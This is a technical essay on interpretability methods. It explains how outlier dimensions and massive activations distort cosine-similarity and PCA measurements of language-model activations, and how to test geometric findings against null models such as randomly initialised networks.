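Anisotropy is the tendency of activations to point in similar directions or to vary mostly along a few. For example, the activations of two unrelated words in the last layer of GPT-2 can have a cosine close to 1. Two random vectors with the same number of dimensions, 768, would almost always have a cosine close to 0 if all directions were equally likely. Anisotropy often comes from an outlier dimension, a single coordinate whose mean or variance is far larger than that of the others.

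Outlier dimensions are real, and some networks can't work without them. The artefact comes from interpreting high cosine similarity as similarity of meaning, or a large first principal component as evidence that the network uses few dimensions.

### Three measures that can disagree

The most common measure of anisotropy is the mean cosine between randomly paired activations. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) estimates it from 10,000 pairs of code samples. The paper also computes the ratio of the length of the mean activation to the mean length of the activations. If all activations are equally long, the mean cosine is the square of this ratio. Both numbers are large when the activations lie to one side of the origin.

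A second measure of anisotropy is the share of variance in the top principal components. PCA subtracts the mean first, so this share doesn't depend on where the activations are centered.

The third is IsoScore, which Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, designed to measure how evenly a cloud fills the space. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the principal components, their definition simplifies to

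IsoScore = [(Σλ)²/Σλ² − 1] / (d − 1)

The fraction (Σλ)²/Σλ² is the effective number of dimensions, which also determines how far apart two random groups can be along a fitted direction. IsoScore is 0 if all the points lie on a line and 1 if every direction has the same variance. If the points are spread evenly across k of the d dimensions, IsoScore is (k − 1)/(d − 1).

A single coordinate can give otherwise unrelated activations a high cosine similarity. In an invented example, activations have 768 coordinates. One is always 50, and the other 767 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product of two such vectors is about 50² = 2,500, and their squared lengths are about 2,500 + 767 = 3,267. Their cosine is therefore about 0.77, although they share only the constant.

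In the second example, activations have 4,096 coordinates with mean 0. One coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The first principal component explains 10,000/(10,000 + 4,095), or 71%, of the variance. The mean cosine is 0 because the large coordinate is positive as often as negative, but that coordinate largely determines each cosine. Two vectors with a value of 100 in that coordinate have a cosine of about 0.71, and changing one of those values to −100 makes the cosine about −0.71.

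| Cloud | Mean cosine | First component's share | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate fixed at 50, 767 ordinary ones | 0.77 | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| One coordinate with standard deviation 100, 4,095 ordinary ones | 0 | 71% | 0.0002 |
| 4,096 ordinary coordinates | 0 | 0.02% | 1 |

Rudman and colleagues conclude that the mean cosine doesn't measure isotropy, since subtracting the average activation brings it close to 0 however uneven the variances are. That is right if isotropy means equal variance in all directions. But the mean cosine is still useful as a baseline, because a cosine of 0.8 means little if random pairs average 0.77.

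IsoScore has a limitation too, which Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. It measures how uneven the variances are but doesn't identify the directions responsible, and removing the dominant directions can lower it. For example, if the variances are 100, 10, 1 and 0.001, the score is 0.07. Removing the first two directions lowers it almost to 0, because the remaining variances are even more unequal.

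### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the mean cosine in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. It was above 0 in nearly every layer and generally rose with depth. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the activations as lying in a narrow cone.

Ethayarajh studied how much a word's activation depends on the sentence by taking the average cosine between occurrences of the same word and subtracting the average cosine between random words to adjust for anisotropy. The adjusted similarity fell with depth, which suggested that deeper layers give words more context-specific representations.

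Even after the baseline is subtracted, the similarity still depends on the size of the constant. In the first example above, suppose that the ordinary coordinates of two activations have a cosine of r. The full cosine is then 0.765 + 0.235r, and subtracting the baseline leaves 0.235r. If the constant were 180 instead of 50, only 0.023r would be left. A word with r = 0.8 would have an adjusted similarity of 0.19 with the smaller constant and 0.02 with the larger one, so growth in one constant can look like growing sensitivity to context. Dividing the adjusted value by 1 minus the baseline recovers r in this example, as does subtracting the average activation before computing any cosines.

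Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few coordinates. The cosine of x and y is the sum of xᵢyᵢ/(‖x‖‖y‖) over all coordinates i, so each term is one coordinate's contribution. They averaged these contributions over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They also removed the largest contributors, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained.

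| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variance explained without the top coordinate | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% | 99% |

The last two columns matter most when comparing activations. A constant coordinate moves all the cosines towards 1 but keeps their order, while a coordinate that varies a lot can change the order. In BERT's layer 11, cosines based on the other 767 coordinates explained only 5% of the variance in the original cosines, so a list of the most similar words would mainly reflect one coordinate.

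The outlier coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had a mean cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Timkey and van Schijndel reran Ethayarajh's analyses without the outlier coordinates, and the results changed considerably.

Setting individual coordinates to zero near the end of the network also showed that the coordinates dominating cosine similarity aren't the ones that matter most for the model's predictions. The mismatch was extreme in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where removing the outlier coordinates hardly changed the output. It was milder in BERT.

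### Massive activations

In larger models, some extreme values occur at only one or two tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single number in the residual stream that is above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141.

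Massive activations differ from the outlier features found in earlier work, which are coordinates with moderately large values at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features by that definition, and none shares a coordinate with a massive activation.

One such token can dominate PCA. The two largest values at the first token of LLaMA2-7B are about 2,557 and −1,507, and their squares sum to about 8.8 million. If the ordinary coordinates have a standard deviation of about 0.5, consistent with Sun and colleagues' measurements, their total variance is about 1,000. In a sample of 1,000 tokens that includes one first token, that token adds about 8,800 to the total variance. The first component would then explain about 90% of the variance, and the plot would show one distant point and a dense clump.

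The mean cosine would hardly change, because only one random pair in 500 includes the first token. Two researchers could therefore both measure the same layer correctly and still disagree about whether it is anisotropic.

Averaging activations over a sentence can hide a first-token outlier without removing its effect. If the first token has a value of 3,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero, the average is about 300 for a sentence of 10 tokens and 150 for one of 20. The first principal component of such averages may then mostly reflect sentence length.

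Sun and colleagues tested whether the model needs these values by changing them at the layer where they first appear. Setting just four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made its predictions useless and cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero made no difference. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over many texts kept accuracy at 69%, so the model depends on these values being present even though they carry almost no information about the text. Timkey and van Schijndel found smaller effects in GPT-2 and XLNet, perhaps partly because they intervened only in the last four layers, where little computation remains.

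This dependence can mislead researchers who delete a subspace to test whether a model uses it. If the first principal component points along a massive activation, deleting it at every token would ruin the model's output, whatever concept the researcher associated with that component. The usual control, deleting a random direction, wouldn't reveal the mistake, because in 4,096 dimensions it removes on average only 1/4,096 of the massive activation's squared length and has almost no effect. A safer experiment leaves the first token and any other tokens with massive activations unchanged.

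### Outliers in recent models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, collected the activations of words in ordinary sentences from 25 models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few principal components explained 95% of the variance, and the number needed rose again just before the output. BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2 did not show this sharp drop in the middle layers.

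The collapse coincided with extreme coordinate values, which reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. If one word in a thousand has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate, that coordinate has a variance of 64,000, so one or two components can account for most of the total variance. Some of the words may have been the first token of the input, where massive activations usually appear. Llama's tokeniser puts a special marker in that position by default and Qwen's doesn't, which may explain part of the difference. Linear probes could still recover features such as tense and number from the collapsed layers, so the models hadn't reduced words to one or two dimensions.

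High mean cosines are still common. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found values between 0.86 and 0.99 in 21 multilingual models, at the layers where different languages looked most alike. However, subtracting the average activation changed a nearest-neighbour score by only 0.003 on average, as expected if the shared part is nearly constant.

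The most extreme case is Mamba, a recurrent language model without attention that updates a running state with each token. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) tested whether the final state could summarize a sentence. For ten sentences on topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and the stock market, the states of Mamba-130M had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999. A probe for classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class, including 322 that belonged in the other.

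Wagh and Singh conclude that the probe's input was effectively constant, but vectors with a cosine of 0.9999 are still 0.8° apart, and small differences can carry information. In another of their tests, a probe on the final state classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79% accuracy, compared with 84% for the average of the model's outputs. Their probe normalised each vector separately, which doesn't remove a direction that all the vectors share. Subtracting the average state and rescaling the differences would have been a fairer test of whether the states contained the grammatical information.

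In their results, the mean cosine also depended strongly on the texts. The averaged outputs had a mean cosine of 0.45 on the ten unrelated sentences but 0.997 on 1,500 pairs from a sentence-similarity benchmark.

Cosine similarity can still rank items usefully when activations are extremely anisotropic. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, studied XLSR-53, a speech model with a coordinate that averages about 27,000 in two late layers. They used cosines between short stretches of audio to search 1,000 Spanish recordings for a spoken word. Ten recordings contained the word, including the one the query came from. With the best layer, 55% of the top ten results were correct, compared with 17% for a standard set of acoustic features. The search also worked in the late layers, where cosines hardly varied.

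But rounding can destroy the ranking. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so every cosine above 0.998 becomes 1. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in the base version of Gemma-3 1B, whose pattern of cosines between emotions correlated only weakly (between 0.17 and 0.25) with the patterns in eleven other models. The paper attributes this to noise in nearly identical cosines, not to an unusual representation of emotion.

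### When cosine fails

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs. How much the alternatives improved on cosine depended mostly on the share of variance in the largest coordinate. In ten models this share was below 1%, and the best alternative improved the correlation with the datasets' labels by only 0.001. In the other nine, comparing the ranks of the coordinates improved the correlation by 0.053, from an average of 0.324 with cosine.

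The mean cosine was a poorer guide to how well cosine similarity worked. In E5-large, a model trained to produce sentence vectors, random sentences had a mean cosine of 0.70, but cosine worked well and the largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance. Mistral-7B had a lower mean cosine, 0.47, but one coordinate held 3% of the variance, and rank-based comparison did better than cosine. This is consistent with the fact that a coordinate preserves the order of the cosines if it is constant but not if it varies. GPT-2 was the worst case, with 41% of the variance in one coordinate and an effective number of dimensions of about two.

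To test the cause, Parupudi deleted the top ten principal components. In the nine models with a dominant coordinate, the average correlation for cosine rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Deleting ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%, which rules out a general benefit from having fewer dimensions. Parupudi acknowledges that deleting the top components also removes any other information they contain.

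### Where outlier dimensions come from

Outliers in a transformer's residual stream tend to line up with single coordinates, even though the stream has no privileged basis in principle and an extreme value could lie along any direction. The likely cause is Adam, the usual optimiser, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of that parameter's gradients. This scaling depends on the choice of coordinate axes, so Adam would train a rotated copy of the network differently. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment that ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes of the alignment and pointed to Adam. The paper's own study of training supports this, and finds that weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, drives the growth of massive activations.

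The optimiser may explain why outliers follow the axes, but the best explanation so far of what they do for the network involves attention sinks, which are uninformative tokens that receive a large share of the attention. The weights in an attention head must add up to 1, so when no earlier token is relevant, the attention still has to go somewhere, and the first token is always available. Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on tokens with massive activations as soon as those activations appear, and that these tokens then add nearly the same vector to every other token. When they trained models with extra learned key and value vectors that could play this role, no massive activations developed.

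*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how normalisation helps turn a massive activation into a sink. Before each attention layer, the model divides a token's activation by its root mean square, which is about √(8.8 million/4,096) = 46 for the first token in LLaMA2-7B. The two massive values become 55 and −32, while an ordinary value of 0.5 becomes 0.01. The resulting vector is almost the same whatever the first word is, so attention heads can rely on it.

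Massive activations may also stabilise training. Many tokens attend to a sink, so their gradients accumulate there. Normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the activation, so a very large activation keeps the accumulated gradient small. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) tested this by weakening the gradients in another way. Massive activations became much smaller while the attention sinks remained, which suggests that a sink doesn't require an extreme activation.

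Token frequency is another possible cause of anisotropy, though the evidence is less clear. Bernas and colleagues tracked the vectors of individual tokens during training and found that, in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less around their average positions (a correlation of about −0.5). They argue that training, mostly in its early stages, then strengthens the directions in which activations already vary. As evidence, they report that in ten models the gradients were much larger along the leading principal components of the activations than along other directions.

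The gradient of a weight matrix is nearly guaranteed to be largest in the directions where the activations vary most. It is a sum of terms δxᵀ, where x is an activation and δ is the error signal for that token, so this would happen even if the error signals were random. Shuffling the error signals among the tokens would show how much of the observed effect exceeds this baseline.

### Whether transformers have to be anisotropic

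In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found anisotropy in character-level language models and in transformers trained on data other than text. These models have no vocabulary of common and rare tokens, which suggests that token frequency is not the whole explanation. In an earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), they also studied untrained layers. They suggested that self-attention needs anisotropic activations to focus sharply on a few tokens, but acknowledged that their analysis of untrained layers leaves out the dynamics of training.

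Machina and Mercer (2024) offered a counterexample in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. The collapse that Li and Subramani found in the middle layers of Pythia 6.9B doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a few extreme tokens can dominate PCA while barely changing the mean cosine similarity.

Parupudi's measurements also count against the strong claim. Several transformers trained to produce sentence vectors had a mean cosine below 0.02, so transformer activations can spread out if the training objective rewards it. Mamba is anisotropic and has no attention, so self-attention can't be the only cause. Anisotropy seems to be a common but avoidable result of training language models in the usual way.

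Anisotropy isn't necessarily a defect. Bernas and colleagues cite work in which preserving or increasing it during training improved performance. They also cite an argument that exactly equal variance in every direction can conflict with forming clear clusters.

### Four repairs

Researchers use four main methods to stop outliers from dominating a measurement. All of them change the analysis and leave the model alone.

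| Repair | What it does | What it leaves | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtracts the average activation | Coordinates with a large variance | Differences between groups, if each group is centred separately |
| Standardising | Centres, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation | Outliers that don't follow the axes | Real differences in scale between coordinates |
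| Removing top components | Centres, then deletes the directions of greatest variance | Outliers beyond the number deleted | Any real structure in those directions |
| Ranking | Replaces each coordinate by its rank within the vector | An average pattern spread over many coordinates | Magnitudes, distances and shapes |

Centring is the mildest correction, because it keeps all the distances between points. It lowers the cosine in the first example from 0.77 to 0 but doesn't help in the second. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) centre the activations before computing any of their measures. In an appendix they also leave out the outlier dimensions, which improves their predictions further, so centring alone hadn't removed the whole effect.

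Timkey and van Schijndel compared the four repairs by how well the resulting word similarities matched human ratings. Standardising was the most reliable and improved nearly every layer. Centring alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers have a very large variance. Removing seven components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Ranking improved every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising. After a suitable repair, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent loss of word meaning towards the output was largely an artefact.

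Standardising works only because outliers tend to lie along the coordinate axes. In the second example, suppose the direction with standard deviation 100 were spread equally over all 4,096 coordinates. Each coordinate would then have the same standard deviation, about 1.9. Dividing them all by 1.9 would shrink the data without changing its shape, so the first component would still explain 71% of the variance. Unlike whitening, standardising doesn't remove correlations between coordinates. It can also amplify noise, because a coordinate that hardly varies gets the same weight as any other.

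Standardising also shrinks the ordinary values in a coordinate with massive activations. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 2,557 in a coordinate, the standard deviation there is about 81. Ordinary values of around 0.5 become 0.006, which practically erases whatever the coordinate encodes about the other 999 tokens. It is better to leave out the first token before computing the averages and standard deviations, and to analyse it separately.

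Ranking is the most robust to a single extreme value. In the first example, the constant coordinate is the highest-ranked of 768 and adds only about 0.004 to the rank correlation between two vectors. But rank correlation measures similarity between pairs of vectors and doesn't produce a corrected cloud of points, so it can't show whether the activations form a circle or a curve.

Removing top components is riskiest for anyone studying shapes. In the ten models without a dominant coordinate, Parupudi found that deleting ten components made cosine similarity perform slightly worse (by 0.014) because those directions carried useful information. Deleting the first two components of the month vectors would remove the circle of months entirely, because the circle lies in those components.

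## Testing a geometric finding against a null model

Centring and the other repairs each address one known problem. A comparison with a null model can also catch problems nobody anticipated.

### The salmon and the random BERT

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon to show that running many tests can produce false positives. A brain scan contains about 130,000 voxels, or small cubes of tissue, and the standard analysis tests each one separately. At a threshold of p < 0.001, about 130 voxels would pass by chance. *Go Figure*, an article about images in neuroscience, points out that the researchers found no active clusters after correcting for the number of tests, although people often cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable. The researchers mentioned the corrected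 result only in the text, while the famous picture shows the uncorrected one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the name for any case in which a full analysis of a system without the relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, illustrated here with geometric examples:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | Reporting the best of 32 layers |
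| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Describing a circle of weekdays by one straight direction |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | A swap of weekdays that would work for a circle or for seven unrelated points |
| Claim mismatch | The measurement concerns something other than the claim | Treating a probe's accuracy as proof that the model uses the information |

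In the paper's BERT with random weights, principal components and a probe both seemed to detect sentiment. This apparent finding involves both estimation error and claim mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and a comparison with random networks deals with much of the mismatch. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with because more data of the same kind doesn't help.

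To test typical probing results against a null model, the paper trained linear probes on pretrained networks and on 100 randomised copies of each. In classifying the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of pretrained BERT did far better than chance. But no layer was distinguishable from the random networks at the usual 0.05 threshold, which means that for each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the pretrained one. The pretrained network's lead grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might reveal a difference there. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

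The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The paper randomised the transformer layers but kept the trained token embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone already had an R² of about 0.45. With random layers, this fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. Trained layers did somewhat better, and the difference in the final layers, though small, was about 25 standard deviations of the random results. The trained layers do add geographical information, but comparing the probe only with guessing would greatly overstate how much.

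### Interpretable features in random transformers

Random networks can also score well on measures of how meaningful a direction is. A sparse autoencoder may return tens of thousands of directions, so researchers often have a language model describe each one and then test the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and altered versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the token embeddings and randomised the rest. Their negative control kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that tokens had no consistent identity.

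They sampled 100 directions from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each direction from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether the active tokens in other examples had been marked correctly. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models.

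Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each direction. This number tended to rise with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. For example, one direction in an untrained network responded only to the word "trainers", which makes it easy to describe. The average score didn't reflect this difference because it measures how accurate a description is, regardless of how simple the direction is.

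Part of the explanation is that text already has the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders look for. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a long list, mostly zeros, of which words or topics are present, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Only the directions change, so an autoencoder can still find the list z. This argument covers a single linear step, but in toy experiments, small nonlinear networks with random weights also preserved the sparsity and sometimes seemed to increase it. The directions found in a random transformer therefore reflect real structure, but that structure comes from the text. Heap and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders find more in trained models.

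In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. They set either the dictionary's directions or the patterns that activate them to random values, kept those fixed, and trained the rest. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge.

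One of their baselines is less random than it sounds. It let each direction move until its cosine with its random starting point fell to 0.8, so the direction could still have a cosine of 0.6 with some learned direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is almost 29 standard deviations above chance. The baselines with frozen parts are a cleaner comparison.

### The test step by step

A comparison with null cases becomes a statistical test as follows:

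1. Choose a statistic T, a single number that is larger when the claimed structure is clearer.
2. Run the whole analysis on the real case to get T_obs, and on B null cases.
3. Compute p = (1 + number of null cases with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

If the real case is no different from the null cases, it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. With B = 99, it has at most a 5% chance of being in the top five. The 1 in the numerator counts the real case itself. Without it, p could be zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

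The statistic needs checking before the test, because no choice of null model can correct a statistic that moves in the wrong direction. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two standard measures of autoencoder quality fell during training at one of their settings, so they would rate an untrained autoencoder above a trained one.

Suppose a researcher sees the weekdays arranged in a ring and wants to know whether training produced the ring. The statistic is the R² of a ring in calendar order fitted to the seven points. The researcher checks four pairs of components in each of 32 layers, and the best of these 128 plots, at layer 14, has an R² of 0.83. The null cases are 99 copies of the model with random weights.

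The researcher chose the best of 128 plots for the real model but looked only at that same layer 14 plot for each of the 99 random networks. None of them reaches 0.83 there, which gives p = 1/100 = 0.01, but this value doesn't account for the choice among plots. If a random network had a 0.1% chance of reaching 0.83 in any one plot, probably none of the 99 would reach it at layer 14. But each network's chance of reaching it in at least one of 128 independent plots would be 12%.

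The correct comparison uses the best of all 128 plots for each random network. If 11 of the 99 networks have a best score of at least 0.83, then p = 12/100 = 0.12, and the ring is weak evidence that training mattered. The same rule applies to any other choice the researcher made after seeing the results, such as which prompts to keep. If a choice depends on judgement and can't be repeated for every null case, the test should use separate data.

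A simpler method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 128 plots, 0.05 becomes about 0.0004, which would take at least 2,559 null cases to reach. The correction is also too cautious here, because plots from neighbouring layers are not independent. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) applies it by dividing a threshold of 0.01 by 120. A test based on random shuffles would need at least 11,999 shuffles to reach that corrected threshold.

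A small p-value doesn't show how large an effect is. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) tested five sets of text vectors with 200 shuffles each, and all five had p = 1/201, the lowest value possible with 200 shuffles. A reader has to compare each real score with the average and spread of its shuffled scores to learn which result was strongest.

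### What each null keeps and destroys

| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Every activation | The link between activations and labels | Are the activations related to the label at all? |
| Coordinates shuffled separately in each group | All distances within a group | Directions that the groups share | Do different groups vary in parallel? |
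| Random rotation | All distances and angles | Alignment with single coordinates and with the next layer's weights | Is a particular coordinate special? |
| Random weights | The inputs and the architecture | Everything that training added | Did training produce the pattern? |
| Smooth surrogate sequences | How quickly similarity fades with separation | Anything tied to particular positions | Is there more than smoothness? |

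A random rotation is useless for testing a shape, because the shape rotates with the points. A ring would fit every rotated copy as well as it fits the original, so all B null cases would tie with the real one and p would be 1. But a random rotation is a good null for a claim about a single coordinate, such as an outlier dimension.

Surrogate sequences are useful for ordered quantities. For the years from 1900 to 2020, for instance, one could measure how the correlation between activations fades as the years get further apart. One would then draw each coordinate of the surrogate from a Gaussian with the same correlations. PCA would turn the surrogates into rippled curves too, so the ripples would not count as evidence of a special mechanism. The kinks that Karkada and colleagues found at the world wars would stand out, because nothing in the surrogates distinguishes 1914 from any other year.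 (Random walks play the same role for paths through a network's layers.)

But the surrogates would be the wrong null for testing the claim that a model represents neighbouring years as similar. They are built to have this property, so the claim would fail the test even if it were true.

### Nulls that are too weak or too strict

Shuffling labels often gives too weak a null model. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measures how closely image networks agree about which words are similar. To control for word length, it shuffles labels only among words of equal length. Every real score was higher than all the shuffled scores, even in comparisons that involved an untrained network, so this result can't show that a network has learned what words mean. The paper also compares each trained network with the untrained one, which tests that claim much better.

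A null model with random weights can be too strict, because a random network keeps much of the real structure in its input. In the part-of-speech experiment, most layers of BERT failed to beat the random networks even though they contained information about parts of speech. Most of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. A random network is therefore the right comparison for testing whether the trained layers computed the information, but not a valid null for testing whether the information is present. When testing what the layers computed, the interesting quantity is how much the trained network adds.

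How strict a test a random network provides also depends on the input. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare features of the input the way many words are, so random layers have less structure from the input to pass on.

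### Different nulls for different measures

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) shows why one analysis may need several nulls. The models learned to answer "left" or "right" to four nonsense words and received a large or small reward for each correct answer. Occasionally, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A model that has inferred the two hidden contexts can change all its answers after a single mistake, whereas one that has only memorised the pairs must relearn them one at a time. Zeng and Wang classified each session by whether the model made this inference.

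They grouped the activations into eight conditions, one for each combination of context, response and reward, and used three measures:

- Decoding accuracy is how well a linear classifier separates the two contexts.
- Cross-condition generalisation is the classifier's accuracy on a pair of conditions left out of its training.
- The parallelism score pairs each condition in one context with one in the other, draws an arrow between them, and averages the cosines between the four arrows.

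Zeng and Wang shuffled the labels to test decoding accuracy. For the other two measures, they shuffled the coordinates separately within each condition. This generally leaves the conditions far apart, so a classifier could still separate the contexts, but the directions between them no longer align. Because much of the separation remains, this null would have been too strict for decoding accuracy. Shuffling the labels would have been too weak a test of shared directions, since it removes the separation between contexts as well as the alignment.

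The parallelism score uses the best of the 24 ways to pair the conditions, which raises the score even for random positions. Zeng and Wang also chose the best pairing for the null data, so the comparison is fair.

Beating these nulls doesn't show that the geometry is related to inference. Just before each new word, decoding accuracy and generalisation for context were about 0.90 in sessions without inference and about 0.93 in sessions with it. The parallelism score differed more, at about 0.60 without inference and 0.70 with it. Zeng and Wang therefore also shuffled the labels "with inference" and "without inference" among the sessions 10,000 times, and corrected the results for all 35 ways of dividing the eight conditions into two equal groups.

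This last shuffle has a weakness because it mixes sessions from different models. Larger models made the inference more often and had higher decoding accuracy for context. The two groups of sessions could therefore differ because they contain different mixes of models, even if inference made no difference within any one model. Shuffling the labels only among sessions of the same model would remove this problem.

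### Geometry that the network doesn't use

A pattern can be real but unrelated to what the network computes. For example, suppose a network receives the temperature and the hours of daylight for each day of the year and has to add them. Temperature lags behind daylight, so the inputs trace a closed loop. Any layer that passes on both numbers contains the loop, and PCA would show the seasons in a ring. This ring comes from the climate. The network only adds, and it would add the two numbers in the same way for a point in the middle of the ring.

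Text also has regularities of this kind, such as the seasonal word counts behind the circle of months. A random network would also contain the ring of seasons, so comparing against one would show that the ring doesn't depend on training. This comparison helps less when training brings a regularity of the data into the activations but later layers ignore it. Only an intervention can show whether later layers use the regularity.

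### When interventions mislead

Deleting part of a network can fail to reveal that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit alone to 0 never changes the output, so each looks unnecessary. Three explanations (A alone, B alone, or both) predict the output equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between A and B, because the two are equally simple. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, which shows that A matters, and the same test works for B.

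Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found a similar problem in small networks trained to keep track of a changing state, such as whether a string of digits has contained an odd number of ones. Deleting the direction that a probe had found lowered the networks' accuracy by less than 5% on two of the tasks. But a new probe, trained on the altered activations, was as accurate as the original, so the information was still there along other directions. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the networks could do the tasks without the information.

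Jiang then deleted one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until the probes were no better than chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and network, this removed between 78% and 98% of the network's advantage over guessing. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 4%.

A large effect can also mislead. On a task about nested brackets, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. The network evidently relied on that direction, but the experiment couldn't show whether it needed the depth information, because the deletion hadn't removed it.

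Interventions also need null models. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random dimensions removed 59% of the transformer's advantage, so Jiang compared 32-dimensional subspaces instead. Deleting the probe's directions then removed 83% of the advantage, compared with 4% for random directions. For single directions, Jiang also used random controls with about the same variance as the probe's direction. Matching variance in this way would also make a fairer control in models with massive activations.

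Transplanting a value from one input to another, known as patching, can produce an effect through a route that the network never uses. Suppose a layer has three units with the values

h₁ = x, h₂ = x, h₃ = 0

and the output is h₁ + 2h₃, which equals x. The network uses only h₁, because it ignores h₂ and h₃ is always zero. Now take the direction that points equally along h₂ and h₃, and patch it from an input with x = 1 into one with x = −1. The activation changes from (−1, −1, 0) to (−1, 0, 1), and the output changes from −1 to 1.

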